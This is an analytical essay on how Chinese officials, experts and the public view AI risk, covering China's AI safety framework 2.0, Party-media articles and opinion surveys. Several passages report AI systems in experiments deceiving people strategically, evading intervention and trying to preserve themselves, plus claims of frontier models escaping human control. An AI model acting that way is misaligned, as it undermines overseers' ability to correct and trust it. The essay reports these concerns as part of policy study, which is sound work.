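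Anyone counting mentions of loss of control in version 2.0 could misread one phrase. The drafters warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". They meant that terrorists might learn from a chatbot how to build such weapons, not that people might lose control of the AI itself.

### What the framework is evidence of

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer took version 2.0 as a sign that China's technical experts and policy advisers were increasingly worried about catastrophe. They quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who wrote in an explainer that the document had brought existential risks into policy considerations. They also think its main audience is Chinese, because the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, which would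 have been a better place to impress foreigners.

A China Media Project article by Alex Colville had argued in July 2025 that this kind of reading was too generous. It responded to earlier work by Sheehan and by Singer, who each saw signs that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. The framework and the content tests both use the word *anquan*, which covers safety and security, and Colville argues that its first meaning in official use is the political security of the regime. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer also contributed to the content standard. Colville thinks the Party's goals limit what any Chinese scientist or company can do in the name of safety, whatever they believe, and he does not accuse these two of insincerity.

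The framework's passages on recursive self-improvement and circuit breakers fit Sheehan and Singer's reading better than the other. Chinese censors would have little reason to write about recursive self-improvement, since a model can produce forbidden political content without improving itself. They would also have little reason to write about circuit breakers, since a filter is a simpler way to block a forbidden answer.

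The passage on weapons is less decisive. The drafters recommended excluding sensitive material on weapons from training data to keep terrorists from learning about them, and many Western safety researchers would approve. However, filtering training data is also one of the methods in the content standard, and a company that has built a system to remove one kind of forbidden knowledge can easily use it to remove another.

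Version 2.0 also includes a scheme for grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. The drafters seem to have had both technical and political worries. Grading by intelligence makes sense if they feared what very capable systems might do on their own. Grading by scale fits the political worry at least as well, because a rumor matters more on a service with 100 million users than on one with a thousand.

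The phrase about humans keeping the final decision does not specify which humans. In China they would be people who answer to the Party. Technical measures that keep an AI system obedient to its operators would satisfy both Yao and Chen, so an official who supports such measures could agree with either.

The two sides partly agree. Sheehan and Singer do not expect China's binding rules to stop focusing mainly on political content. They also think China still gives development more weight than risk, in words and in practice. Colville supports dialogue between scientists on catastrophic risks. He relies mostly on binding requirements for companies, while Sheehan and Singer rely on a voluntary framework. This evidence supports the China Media Project's account of what the state enforces, as well as Sheehan and Singer's view that the advice reaching the state has changed. A binding standard that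 let the CAC refuse a launch because a model had resisted shutdown would be much stronger evidence of official concern than another edition of the framework.

Colville also points out that some Western safety writers count AI-assisted authoritarian control as a catastrophic risk in its own right. If they are right, the same Chinese rules could reduce the danger of runaway AI while increasing the danger of such control. Better wording in the framework can't resolve this objection.

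### A medium-to-low priority

An institution can accept the scientists' argument and still not act on it. For example, the state-affiliated think tank in issue 24 of Concordia AI's newsletter agreed that AGI could escape human control but gave the problem a medium-to-low priority.

This ranking is compatible with both Chen's essay and the framework. Chen was writing about threats he considered current, so he had no particular reason to include one that analysts expected much later. The framework is a catalogue of nearly thirty risks, which did not have to be ranked. The think tank did have to rank them, so its report is more informative than the framework about which risks mattered most, although it represents the view of one institution and not that of the leadership.

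Ranking dangers by how near they are is sensible when the remedy is quick, but it works badly when the remedy takes longer than the warning allows, as it would if Zeng Yi is right about superintelligence. A danger should also move up the ranking as it gets closer, even if no one's values change. The 2026 framework's language on self-improvement gives the think tank a reason to revisit its estimate.

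People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, has meanwhile begun to publish the scientists' concern in some detail. In *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理* ("Leading global AI governance by supplying more international public goods"), published there in August 2026, Xue Lan and Chen Ying (2026) wrote that AI systems in certain experiments had deceived people strategically, evaded intervention and tried to preserve themselves. They acknowledged that this had mostly happened in simulated tests but thought the potential risk too serious to ignore. A website supervised by the Party's propaganda department republished the article. Xue had held such views for years but could now reach a new audience with them.

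A People's Daily article of 1 December 2026 is more typical of how Party writers handle the subject. Zhang Hongshi (2026), in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the construction of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), listed loss of control in the same sentence as deepfakes, data abuse and models that make things up. He called for audit trails and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and for better rules on algorithm filing. Like Xue and Chen Ying, he presented his proposals as carrying out Xi's July remarks about keeping AI under human control. Zhang runs a provincial academy of social sciences in Guangxi and is not an AI specialist. His article is weak evidence that he personally worries about losing control of AI, but it shows that a provincial Party official can now treat the problem as an ordinary one for the state to manage.

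## What surveys show about the Chinese public

Most polls find people in China more positive about AI than people in Western countries, but results on how worried Chinese people are vary widely. In a 2026 survey by University College London, under 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would mean fewer jobs. A year earlier, the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business surveyed about 11,800 working professionals, and 85.5% indicated that they might lose their jobs to AI within three years, according to The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026).

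Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a year. The business school asked professionals about their own prospects, and someone can think they might lose their job without worrying about the number of jobs in the country. Much of the apparent disagreement between other surveys also comes from who answered and exactly what the pollsters asked.

### International polls

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), led by the University of Melbourne, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries online. In China, 69% of respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. These figures appear in The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a reprint of the New York Times article on Chinese optimism.

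The polling company Ipsos found a larger majority. Between 21 March and 4 April 2025, it asked adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with less than 45% of Americans, according to Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which analyzes the Ipsos data, reports that agreement in China has risen by 9 percentage points since 2022. It says Ipsos supplied the 2025 figures for China directly and may not have published them in its own report.

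The two Chinese results are at least 16 points apart. "Risks" is a more alarming word than "drawbacks", and a question about products and services may make people think of shopping apps instead of unemployment or war. Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, a format that tends to attract agreement. Wording probably doesn't explain the gap between China and the United States, though, since each company asked the same question in both countries and found a large gap.

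In November 2025 the public relations firm Edelman reported that 87% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States (*Trust in AI far higher in China than West, poll shows* (2025)). "Trust" could mean believing that a chatbot gives correct answers or that the companies behind it behave well. The Melbourne researchers asked employees a more specific question, whether they would rely on AI's output at work and share the information it needs. Qian reports that 73% of Chinese respondents were willing to, compared with 52% of Americans.

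Online surveys probably make the Chinese public look more enthusiastic about AI than it is. In the Melbourne study, more than 80% of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, as did similar shares in India and Nigeria. But Stanford HAI notes that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern, with more AI use in richer countries, and warns that online samples in emerging economies can overrepresent young, urban and educated people. The Melbourne study found that differences between countries remained after controlling for age and education. This is reassuring, but the adjustment can't capture the opinions of people who never take online surveys.

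China is also less unusual than a comparison with America suggests. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 72% of employees in emerging economies use AI at work, compared with 49% in advanced ones. Ipsos found that Indonesians were about as excited about AI as the Chinese. In both countries fewer than half of respondents said AI products made them nervous, though that minority could still be large.

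Some international polls leave out China. In 2026, the consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about Chinese AI but did not poll people in China, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*.

### Urban residents in 2019 and 2023

The best evidence of growing concern comes from surveys by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, of 4,000 adult internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. It selected 20 cities of different sizes and set quotas so that the samples would match each city's population. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, converted answers on a five-point scale to scores out of 100, so a score of 60 describes how strongly people agreed on average, not the percentage who agreed.

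The score for "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points between the two surveys, while the score for optimism about AI fell. Both changes appeared among younger and older people, and among those with and without a degree. Agreement that China was among the world leaders in AI also fell, from about 70 to about 60.

Yang and Zhang interpret these changes as a move from blind enthusiasm to a calmer, more rational attitude. But they also found that people had become more anxious about keeping up with technology, especially those over 35 and those without degrees. The anxiety may have been reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a calmer attitude.

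The fall in optimism between 2019 and 2023 seems to conflict with the rise that Ipsos measured between 2022 and 2025. One possible explanation is that opinion follows China's position in the AI race with America. The academy ran its second survey eight months after ChatGPT's release made Chinese AI look backward, and Ipsos ran its 2025 survey shortly after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model. If this explanation is right, some of the optimism in the international polls is national pride and could fade if Chinese companies fell behind again. The academy could test this by running a third survey with the same questions.

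### Worry about work

In the academy's 2023 survey, the statement "I worry AI may replace my job" scored about 45. That is below the midpoint under either usual method of converting a five-point scale, so the average respondent leaned towards disagreeing. Younger people and those without degrees were somewhat more worried.

More recent Chinese surveys found more anxiety. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* cites a Tencent Research Institute survey of more than 3,000 internet users in September 2025. Nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills, and the youngest respondents reported the most anxiety about their occupations. In a People's Daily survey of young people that year, 71.59% were concerned about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", their second-biggest worry, after the cost of housing and living. But the question combined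 employment with AI, so people worried only about finding a good job could also have said yes.

The kind of work people do may partly explain the difference between these results and University College London's. ChinaTalk estimates that about 72% of Chinese workers have jobs that require them to be physically present, such as building or cooking, compared with 47% in the United States. These workers have less immediate reason to fear a chatbot than the professionals the business school surveyed, so most people in a national sample could be fairly relaxed even if office workers were frightened. Workers in physical jobs may become more worried, however. PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* reports that food delivery robots are spreading and could threaten the jobs of millions of couriers.

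National income may also matter. In 34 of the 37 countries in Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to increase them. This worry tended to be greatest in rich countries, while in some middle-income countries around four in ten people or more were unsure. Low worry in a middle-income country can therefore mean that many people are undecided.

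A person can also feel both hope and fear about AI. Research by the American bank Citigroup on China's transition to AI found that heavy users tended to believe most strongly both that AI might replace them and that it would help them in their work. If pollsters asked only whether AI does more good than harm, they would count many of these people as optimists.

### Sixty Chinese and 52 German respondents

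A small comparison with Germany suggests that Chinese respondents take risks into account but see fewer of them. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave each participant 15 scenarios drawn at random from 71. The scenarios described what AI might do within ten years, from raising the standard of living to regarding humans as a threat. Participants rated how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable each was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

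The Chinese participants gave the scenarios an average risk of 3.5 and an average benefit of 21.5. The Germans saw more risk (18.4) and less benefit (7.1). The two groups differed most on desirability, which averaged about +20 for the Chinese and −12 for the Germans. They did not differ significantly in how likely they thought the scenarios were.

The researchers also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit each contributed to a scenario's desirability. Risk and benefit had almost equal weight for the Chinese participants (−0.46 and +0.48), while benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the Germans (+0.72 against −0.34). These results don't fit the idea that Chinese people like AI because they ignore its dangers.

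The survey is weak evidence about China as a whole. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and relatives. The median age of the Chinese participants was 28, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Each person rated only 15 scenarios, so about 13 Chinese participants rated any given one. Every Chinese participant who rated misuse by criminals gave it the highest possible risk, but this result comes from a small number of people.

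The two groups also showed no statistically significant difference on either the positive or the negative items of a standard questionnaire on general attitudes to AI. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison by Sindermann and colleagues, in which Chinese participants were more accepting of AI than Germans but not clearly less afraid of it.

### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

The most detailed survey of Chinese views on catastrophic risk, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), covers students at the country's two most prestigious universities. In April 2024, Corvino and Li questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They recruited participants through "Treehole", online forums open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each. They took many questions from American polls, mostly from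 2022 and 2023, so that readers could compare the answers.

| Question | Students who agreed or worried | Students who disagreed or did not worry | American polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 43% | 51–61% in favor |
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 7% | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Worry about AI's effects on one's daily life | 31% | 49% | 72% worried little or not at all |
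| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% | 55–82% wanted their own government to regulate it |
| AI will develop safely without US-Chinese cooperation | 26% | 61% | No close equivalent |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 64% | 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% | 67% thought this at least moderately likely |

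The students were more optimistic than Americans about AI's effects on society and less afraid of extinction, but they were more likely to worry about AI in their daily lives. Commentators who describe the Chinese as carefree about AI usually quote the question about good and harm. Answers to the question about daily worry would give a different impression.

Two other results seem to contradict each other. When Corvino and Li asked students to rank the risks of AI by how concerning they were, surveillance or loss of privacy came first, misinformation second and existential risk third. But when asked to rank the most likely causes of human extinction, students put misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

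The rankings are compatible because they compare human extinction from AI with different things. A student may think AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still worry more about extinction from AI than about biased algorithms. The first question was about concern, which depends on both how bad and how likely an outcome is, while the second was only about likelihood. "Existential risk" is also broader than "misaligned AI", since it could include people using AI to start a war.

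A worried minority could also have pushed existential risk up the first list, where it received the second-highest number of first-place votes. Surveillance came first with 26.6%, which left about 73% for at least six other risks, or roughly 12% each on average. The 17% of students who thought AI could threaten the human race would have been enough to put existential risk near the top, even if most of the others dismissed it. AI's last place among causes of extinction isn't peculiar to China either, since American adults also ranked it last in a similar poll by the research group Rethink Priorities.

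The 85% in favor of regulation is harder to interpret. Corvino and Li acknowledge that this answer matches the government's preference and that students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. They did not ask whether the government should regulate other things, such as food or banking, so the result may show a general acceptance of state control more than concern about AI. American support was nearly as high in one poll and much lower in another that specified a federal agency, so wording matters here too.

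Students supported regulating AI but not stopping its development. A separate Chinese survey by Zeng Yi's Center for Long-Term AI found the same difference. About 91% of participants supported compulsory ethics, safety and governance rules for large models used in social services, but only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

These students do not represent the Chinese public well. They are young, academically exceptional and live in Beijing, and many can expect better careers than the couriers and clerks whose jobs AI may threaten. They do not represent China's leadership either. Some may run ministries or companies in 2050, but today's leaders are decades older and receive advice and intelligence that students do not. Among the students, men were more optimistic than women (83% against 76%), and those at Tsinghua, who reported knowing more about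 AI, were less likely than those at Peking University to think it would surpass human intelligence.

### Attempts to sort public opinion

Two studies have used social media posts to classify public concern about AI. Li and Li (2024), in *Types and evolution of public risk perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 4.3 million Twitter and Reddit posts from 2012 to 2023. They used software to identify the subject of each post and grouped the subjects into six kinds of risk: opaque information, uncontrolled innovation, ethics, unreliable decisions, jobs and privacy. They then assigned posts to countries by internet address.

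In the posts assigned to China, jobs were the most common concern (26%), followed by privacy (23%) and unreliable decisions (21%). Uncontrolled innovation, the category closest to loss of control, made up only 2%. Among Americans, the most common concern was unreliable decisions (41%), and jobs made up only 8%.

The classification is clear, but the Chinese figures are nearly worthless as a measure of opinion in China. The Chinese authorities block both platforms, so people there usually need a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, to post on them. Li and Li removed posts sent through VPNs because they could not tell where they were written. The rule was sensible for most countries, but in China it excluded the people they wanted to study. The remaining posts may come from visitors, users with foreign phone contracts or people the software placed in the wrong country,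 since it located only 76% of addresses correctly.

*Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) examines 395 articles on WeChat and 372 answers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, all published before 2021. Researchers, journalists and technology companies wrote most of the WeChat articles, while about two-thirds of the Zhihu answers came from the general public. The paper classifies each text by whether it presents AI as a risk, an opportunity or both.

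Zhihu users had stronger opinions in both directions. About 39% of their answers stressed risk and 19% opportunity, compared with 27% and 7% on WeChat. WeChat authors wrote most about legal responsibility, privacy and bias, while Zhihu users paid more attention to unemployment and inequality, and some feared that a conscious AI would manipulate people. Their ideas about AI threatening humanity often came from American films and television.

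The groups also disagreed about remedies. Of the WeChat recommendations, 31% were for laws and standards. The most common advice on Zhihu, at 28%, was for people to improve themselves and adapt, for instance by learning to program. Only 5% of the WeChat recommendations were of this kind.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer argue that the anxiety they found contradicts the common view that Chinese people are unusually positive about technology. Their sample can't quite show this, because they searched for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", and people who write about ethics are more likely to see a problem. Zhihu's users are also mostly educated, and many work in technology. The study is better evidence of how experts' and ordinary users' worries differ than of how many people worry.

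Both studies sort texts, so neither can show which concerns go together in the same person. A survey could show this by asking each respondent about jobs, surveillance, extinction and trust in the government, then grouping people with similar answers. Citigroup's finding about heavy users suggests that one group would be both hopeful and anxious.

### Experience of growth

The most common explanation for Chinese optimism is that technology has improved people's lives within living memory. The Star's reprint quotes the writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now lives under the flight path of delivery drones. Chinese companies have also added AI to everyday apps, usually for free. In the Ipsos survey, 78% of Chinese respondents expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026)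 similarly cites practical benefits and a society used to rapid change.

High levels of trust and use in other emerging economies support this. But the academy's surveys are evidence against the simplest version, that using AI makes people like it. Between 2019 and 2023, the share of people who had encountered facial recognition, smart home devices and other AI products rose, but optimism fell.

Qian thinks much of the apparent optimism is resignation. Rapid growth in the 1990s came with mass layoffs, and more than 24 million workers in state enterprises had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In the northeastern province of Liaoning, nearly 1,700 people a day were losing theirs. The government offered retraining and allowances, but these were often inadequate or never arrived. Qian argues that people learned to treat such upheavals as inevitable and to focus on adapting. Someone who rushes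 to learn about AI may therefore be doing so out of fear of being left behind.

Qian's explanation fits several results that the simpler explanation does not. Zhihu users mostly recommended self-improvement, and more than 60% of the academy's respondents said they were actively learning about AI even as anxiety rose. It also explains how people could expect to lose work and still call AI beneficial. But it doesn't explain why the youngest workers are often the most anxious, since they were not yet working, or even born, during the layoffs. They may have learned the attitude from their parents, or they may be anxious because they are looking for work when youth unemployment is close to 17%. Comparing people in the northeast with people in the Pearl River Delta, which boomed in the same years, would help test Qian's explanation against the others.

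### Trust in state control

Some Chinese people may feel safe because they believe the government has AI under control. Parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the state would not permit harmful ones. Xinhua also credits "stronger legal safeguards", but it is a state news agency and has an incentive to credit the government.

International data provide some support for a link between trust in government and optimism about AI. According to Stanford HAI, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and both countries are optimistic about the technology. In the United States, where people are much less optimistic, only 31% trust theirs. In Li and Li's statistical model, greater political trust is also associated with less concern about AI, but predicted concern changes by less than half a percent across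 the whole range of trust. More effective government, which one might also expect to reassure people, is associated with slightly greater concern in the same model.

The student survey is often cited here, but students can want regulation without trusting the regulator. People who felt fully protected might see less need for new rules. The students' main concern was surveillance, and the state operates much of the surveillance in China. Some may have been thinking of companies that collect personal data, but the result is hard to reconcile with complete confidence in the authorities.

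### Censored bad news

People may also be optimistic because they hear less about what goes wrong. The New York Times found that censors had removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars and that state media had compared taxi drivers' fears to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines. China also lacks the independent trade unions that are among AI's main critics in the West. In a 2019 study that Brauner and colleagues describe, Chinese people who used more media saw greater benefits in AI but no more or less risk, as one might expect if coverage were mostly favorable.

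Some bad news about AI still reaches the public, however. In the academy's 2023 survey, 49% of respondents had followed news about criminals using AI for telephone and online fraud, more than had followed any other AI story. The police had publicized a case in which a businessman lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes. Fraud is a safe subject because the police are shown fighting it. Participants in the German comparison also rated criminal misuse as the highest risk. Censorship may therefore affect which dangers people think about more than whether they think about danger.

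Respondents may also censor themselves, more likely on government regulation and cooperation with America, where the Party has a known position, than on their own worries. They seem to have reported worries even when officials might not welcome them. Large majorities in several surveys said they were anxious about their jobs or skills, and students ranked surveillance as their top concern even though their WeChat IDs could identify them.

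Pollsters can use a list experiment to check whether people are hiding critical views. They give two random groups the same list of statements, but add a sensitive one to one group's list, such as "The government uses AI to watch people too closely." Each person says only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit agreeing with the sensitive one. The difference between the groups' average totals estimates the share of people who agree with it. If that share were much higher than when people are asked directly, the favorable answers in ordinary polls would deserve less trust.

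## How far public statements reveal what Chinese elites believe

Pollsters can survey thousands of ordinary Chinese people about AI, but outsiders can't survey ministers or the heads of state laboratories in the same way. Most classifications of elite views therefore rely on speeches, essays and official documents. What someone in China publishes about AI depends partly on what they believe, but also on their job, their audience and what editors and superiors will allow.

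### What each kind of source can show

The table ranks seven kinds of source by authority, starting with those closest to the leadership's own position. The order is rough. For example, a Central Committee decision binds the Party more formally than a speech does, but the leader's speeches have more effect on what everyone else writes.

| Kind of source | Good evidence of | Weak evidence of |
|---|---|---|
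| Speech by the top leader | The line that officials and editors will repeat | The leader's private estimate of the danger |
| Central Committee text | What the leadership agreed to put in writing | Which leaders cared about a particular phrase |
| Article in a Party journal | What Party editors want officials to read | Whether the leadership has adopted the argument |
| Ministry document | What one agency wants, and what it can make companies do | Other agencies' views |
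| Standards body's text | The technical concerns of the experts who drafted it | Whether anyone will enforce it |
| Named expert's statement | That person's view, within the limits censors set | How many colleagues agree |
| State-media editorial | The message for a particular audience that week | What any particular official believes |

The most authoritative sources are often the least useful for learning what a particular person thinks. So many people work on a Central Committee text that it reveals almost nothing about what any one of them thinks. A scientist's lecture can reveal a lot about the scientist's own views but very little about policy.

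Lower-ranking texts also copy higher-ranking ones. On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was a "thousand-li horse", a legendary horse that can run about 500 kilometers in a day, and that it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, used the phrase as the headline of a commentary, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* ("Let the thousand-li horse of AI run both fast and steadily"). Meng Fanzhe (2026) repeated it in *People's Daily* on 6 August, in *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Riding the thousand-li horse of AI well"). On 11 August, scholars in the provincial Party journal *Qunzhong* answered questions that Xi had posed in the speech (*作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, "Answering the questions of the age on AI"). Treating the speech and these three texts as four independent signs of concern would count the speech four times.

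The writers' own additions to the borrowed phrases are more informative. The website's commentator illustrated the dangers with biased algorithms, filter bubbles and invasions of privacy. Five days later, the same website published Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which discussed the Hugging Face break-in. Zhong cited the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and wrote that more and more people considered the risk real. In *Qunzhong*, Tang Shiqi, a dean at Peking University, argued that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds, and that relations with it would be complicated and dangerous until people stopped deceiving and fighting one another. Xi had set the topic, but the writers had some freedom in how they responded to it.

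A warning may also be a convention of the genre. In his half of Arcesati and Creemers's commentary, Rogier Creemers says that experts close to the Chinese state very commonly explain a new technology, list its benefits and risks, and then tell the authorities how to guide it. A list of risks in such a text is therefore weak evidence that its author is alarmed. Readers can learn more from which risk the author discusses at length and whether the proposed remedies would address it.

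### The dispute over sincerity

Some outsiders doubt that China has a real debate about AI risk. Thomas Mahnken, who heads an American defense think tank, told Congress in 2025 that he suspected "no parallel conversation" was going on there. Others accept that the conversation exists but think it is meant to make China look responsible abroad, or that the speakers are following the Party line.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an article in the newsletter Logogram that quotes Mahnken, considers it quite unlikely that Chinese scientists' warnings about AI risk are mainly for foreigners. Most of its quotations from Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo come from Chinese-language platforms, and many come from speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted in English. If the aim was to deceive foreigners, the effort was very badly run, and it mainly affected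 opinion in China.

The publication history of Zeng Yi's interview about superintelligence supports Logogram. People's Daily published it in Chinese five weeks before the English version appeared in China Daily, with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. If the interview had been part of a campaign to impress foreigners, it would more likely have appeared first in English and without the note, although newspapers add such notes routinely.

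Still, a text published in Chinese may also be written for foreign readers. According to 世界新聞網, Henry Gao took Chen Yixin's essay in a Chinese magazine as a message to foreign competitors as well as Chinese technology companies. Ministers know that foreign governments translate what they write, while a professor lecturing at a domestic event has much less reason to expect this.

It is harder to rule out that speakers are following the Party line. Logogram acknowledges that prudent people avoid contradicting official guidelines and that prominent figures sometimes promote a message on instruction, but argues that intellectuals have considerable leeway while the leadership has not settled its position. If so, a warning made before the leadership took a position is better evidence of belief than the same warning made afterwards. In 2015, when there was no official line on superintelligence to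 follow, Huang wrote about machines surpassing the human brain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of officials privately worry about losing control of AI. Before the leader mentions the subject, 20% of the worried officials and 2% of the others raise it in public, so about four in five of those who speak are actually worried. After the leader gives a speech on it, 90% of the worried officials and 80% of the others repeat the leader's phrase. Only about a third of the speakers are then actually worried, barely more than the 30% among all officials.

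Logogram also suspects that some experts talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted technologists, especially those whose interest is recent and lacks substance. These two criteria give different results for Huang, who has the longer record, and Zhou, whose laboratory does far more safety research.

### What silence can hide

Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* points out that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. This omission would be informative if a security minister who feared extinction would probably have mentioned it, but a minister with Chen's duties might have left it out either way. In the invented example, 80% of worried officials and 98% of the others stay quiet before the leader speaks, so an official's silence would lower the chance that the official is worried only from 30% to about 26%.

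Officials who are alarmed about AI have reasons to keep quiet. Even Zhong Yan, who took loss of control seriously, said that refusing to develop and use AI was not an option. In June 2026, Yang Jianlei published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("What we need more as AI grows stronger") in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a Party periodical that also appears on *Qiushi*'s website. Yang wrote that AI is a tool without consciousness of its own and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to "strategic misjudgment". A junior official who wanted AI development to stop could reasonably take this as advice not to say so.

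It is safer for Chinese writers to quote foreigners or blame them. In September a Guangming website carried a Global Times report, translated by Cowhig, about three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Yu Yongjie of the Beijing Youth Daily argued in *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding 'deadly weapons'") that the danger came from the people who control the technology. Yu thought Chinese society was more optimistic because people trusted the state to correct any force that harmed their basic welfare. But Yu would not call the fear of AI groundless. Editors may print such articles because they find the danger credible, because the articles make American companies look reckless, or both.

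People can also hide enthusiasm. The DeepSeek founder's remarks to investors about general intelligence became public through a leak, and a company worried about losing access to foreign chips has reason not to say it is close to superintelligence. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (2026), Michael Parekh says China is not producing essays like those in which American laboratory heads discuss AI's dangers. He concludes that China acknowledges the risks at the top and gets on with releasing products. But Chinese executives have less room for public argument, so the lack of essays is poor evidence of what they think.

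*"Magnifica Humanitas" and Xi Jinping's Thought on AI* (Introvigne, 2026) examines a long essay on AI by the Party secretary of Renmin University that did not mention surveillance. Introvigne thinks the omission was deliberate, because raising the subject would call into question practices that the Party considers indispensable. If he is right, the omission shows that the topic is off limits in such a publication, but not what the secretary privately believes.

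### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The byline is Qing Yuan, with no post or institution. Official Chinese outlets often use pen names for collective work, so the author could be an editor, an official or a committee.

Most of the article is a conventional account of why AI is hard to govern and why existing international arrangements fall short. The famous sentence comes in a paragraph on cross-border risks, after forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan called the next risk "even more alarming" and stated as fact that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author presented it as a possibility that, during a *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), AI could develop goals at odds with human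 expectations and even threaten human survival.

Qing Yuan concluded that no country could handle these risks alone, and later in the article praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had helped set up in Shanghai, and criticized unilateral export controls. The warning therefore supports China's diplomacy, which is a reason for caution in treating it as evidence of sincere belief, though someone who sincerely feared extinction might also want a global organization.

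Thibodeau translates *zhineng baofa* as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers prefer the looser "intelligence burst". An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement at an accelerating rate, while a burst could mean a period of fast progress. Chinese has a closer equivalent of the technical term, *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), which uses the word for a bomb exploding. *Baofa* is the usual word for a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out. Yu Huaxin (2026), in *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"), used *zhineng baozha* three months earlier for a stage in which automated researchers do ten years' work in one year or less.

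Qing Yuan did not use *baozha*, which gives some support to the translation "burst", but the context favors "explosion". The author had already described advanced AI agents as continually evolving by themselves, and the idea that AI might acquire unexpected goals in the process is part of the standard argument about runaway self-improvement. One column by another writer cannot settle the usage, but a search of Chinese technical papers could show whether researchers treat the two words as interchangeable. The choice of translation does not affect the wording about human survival.

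Matt Sheehan, as Thibodeau reports, called Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi* the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The obvious earlier texts of similar or higher rank do not go as far. Xi's July speech ranks higher, but the passages foreign analysts quote from it are about preventing loss of control. Zeng's January interview was in *People's Daily*, but he was speaking for himself. Zhong Yan's July article on *Qiushi*'s website attributed the fear for human survival to Elon Musk. Qing Yuan's warning is a real change because it appeared in the journal itself, without attribution to anyone else.

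Sheehan's claim is about language, so it can be true even if policy has not changed. Thibodeau notes that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some may take it as only the journal's own view. That interpretation is right only if no senior leader ordered the warning or has adopted it since. *Qiushi*'s other recent articles give it some support because they differ in emphasis. In September the journal promoted an article by Chen Kaihua, a professor, about how AI in scientific research could help China catch up "asymmetrically" with its rivals.

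Later official writing also fits this interpretation. On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, published a front-page article in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he warned about deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms, and wanted a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time. Hoje Macau's account mentions no threat to human survival. Introvigne claims that a long theoretical essay in *Study Times* is "always a signal" of the Party's line. If that rule held for *Qiushi* and Fu's article too, the Party would have sent two rather different signals in ten days. It seems more likely that each author wrote about their own institution's concerns.

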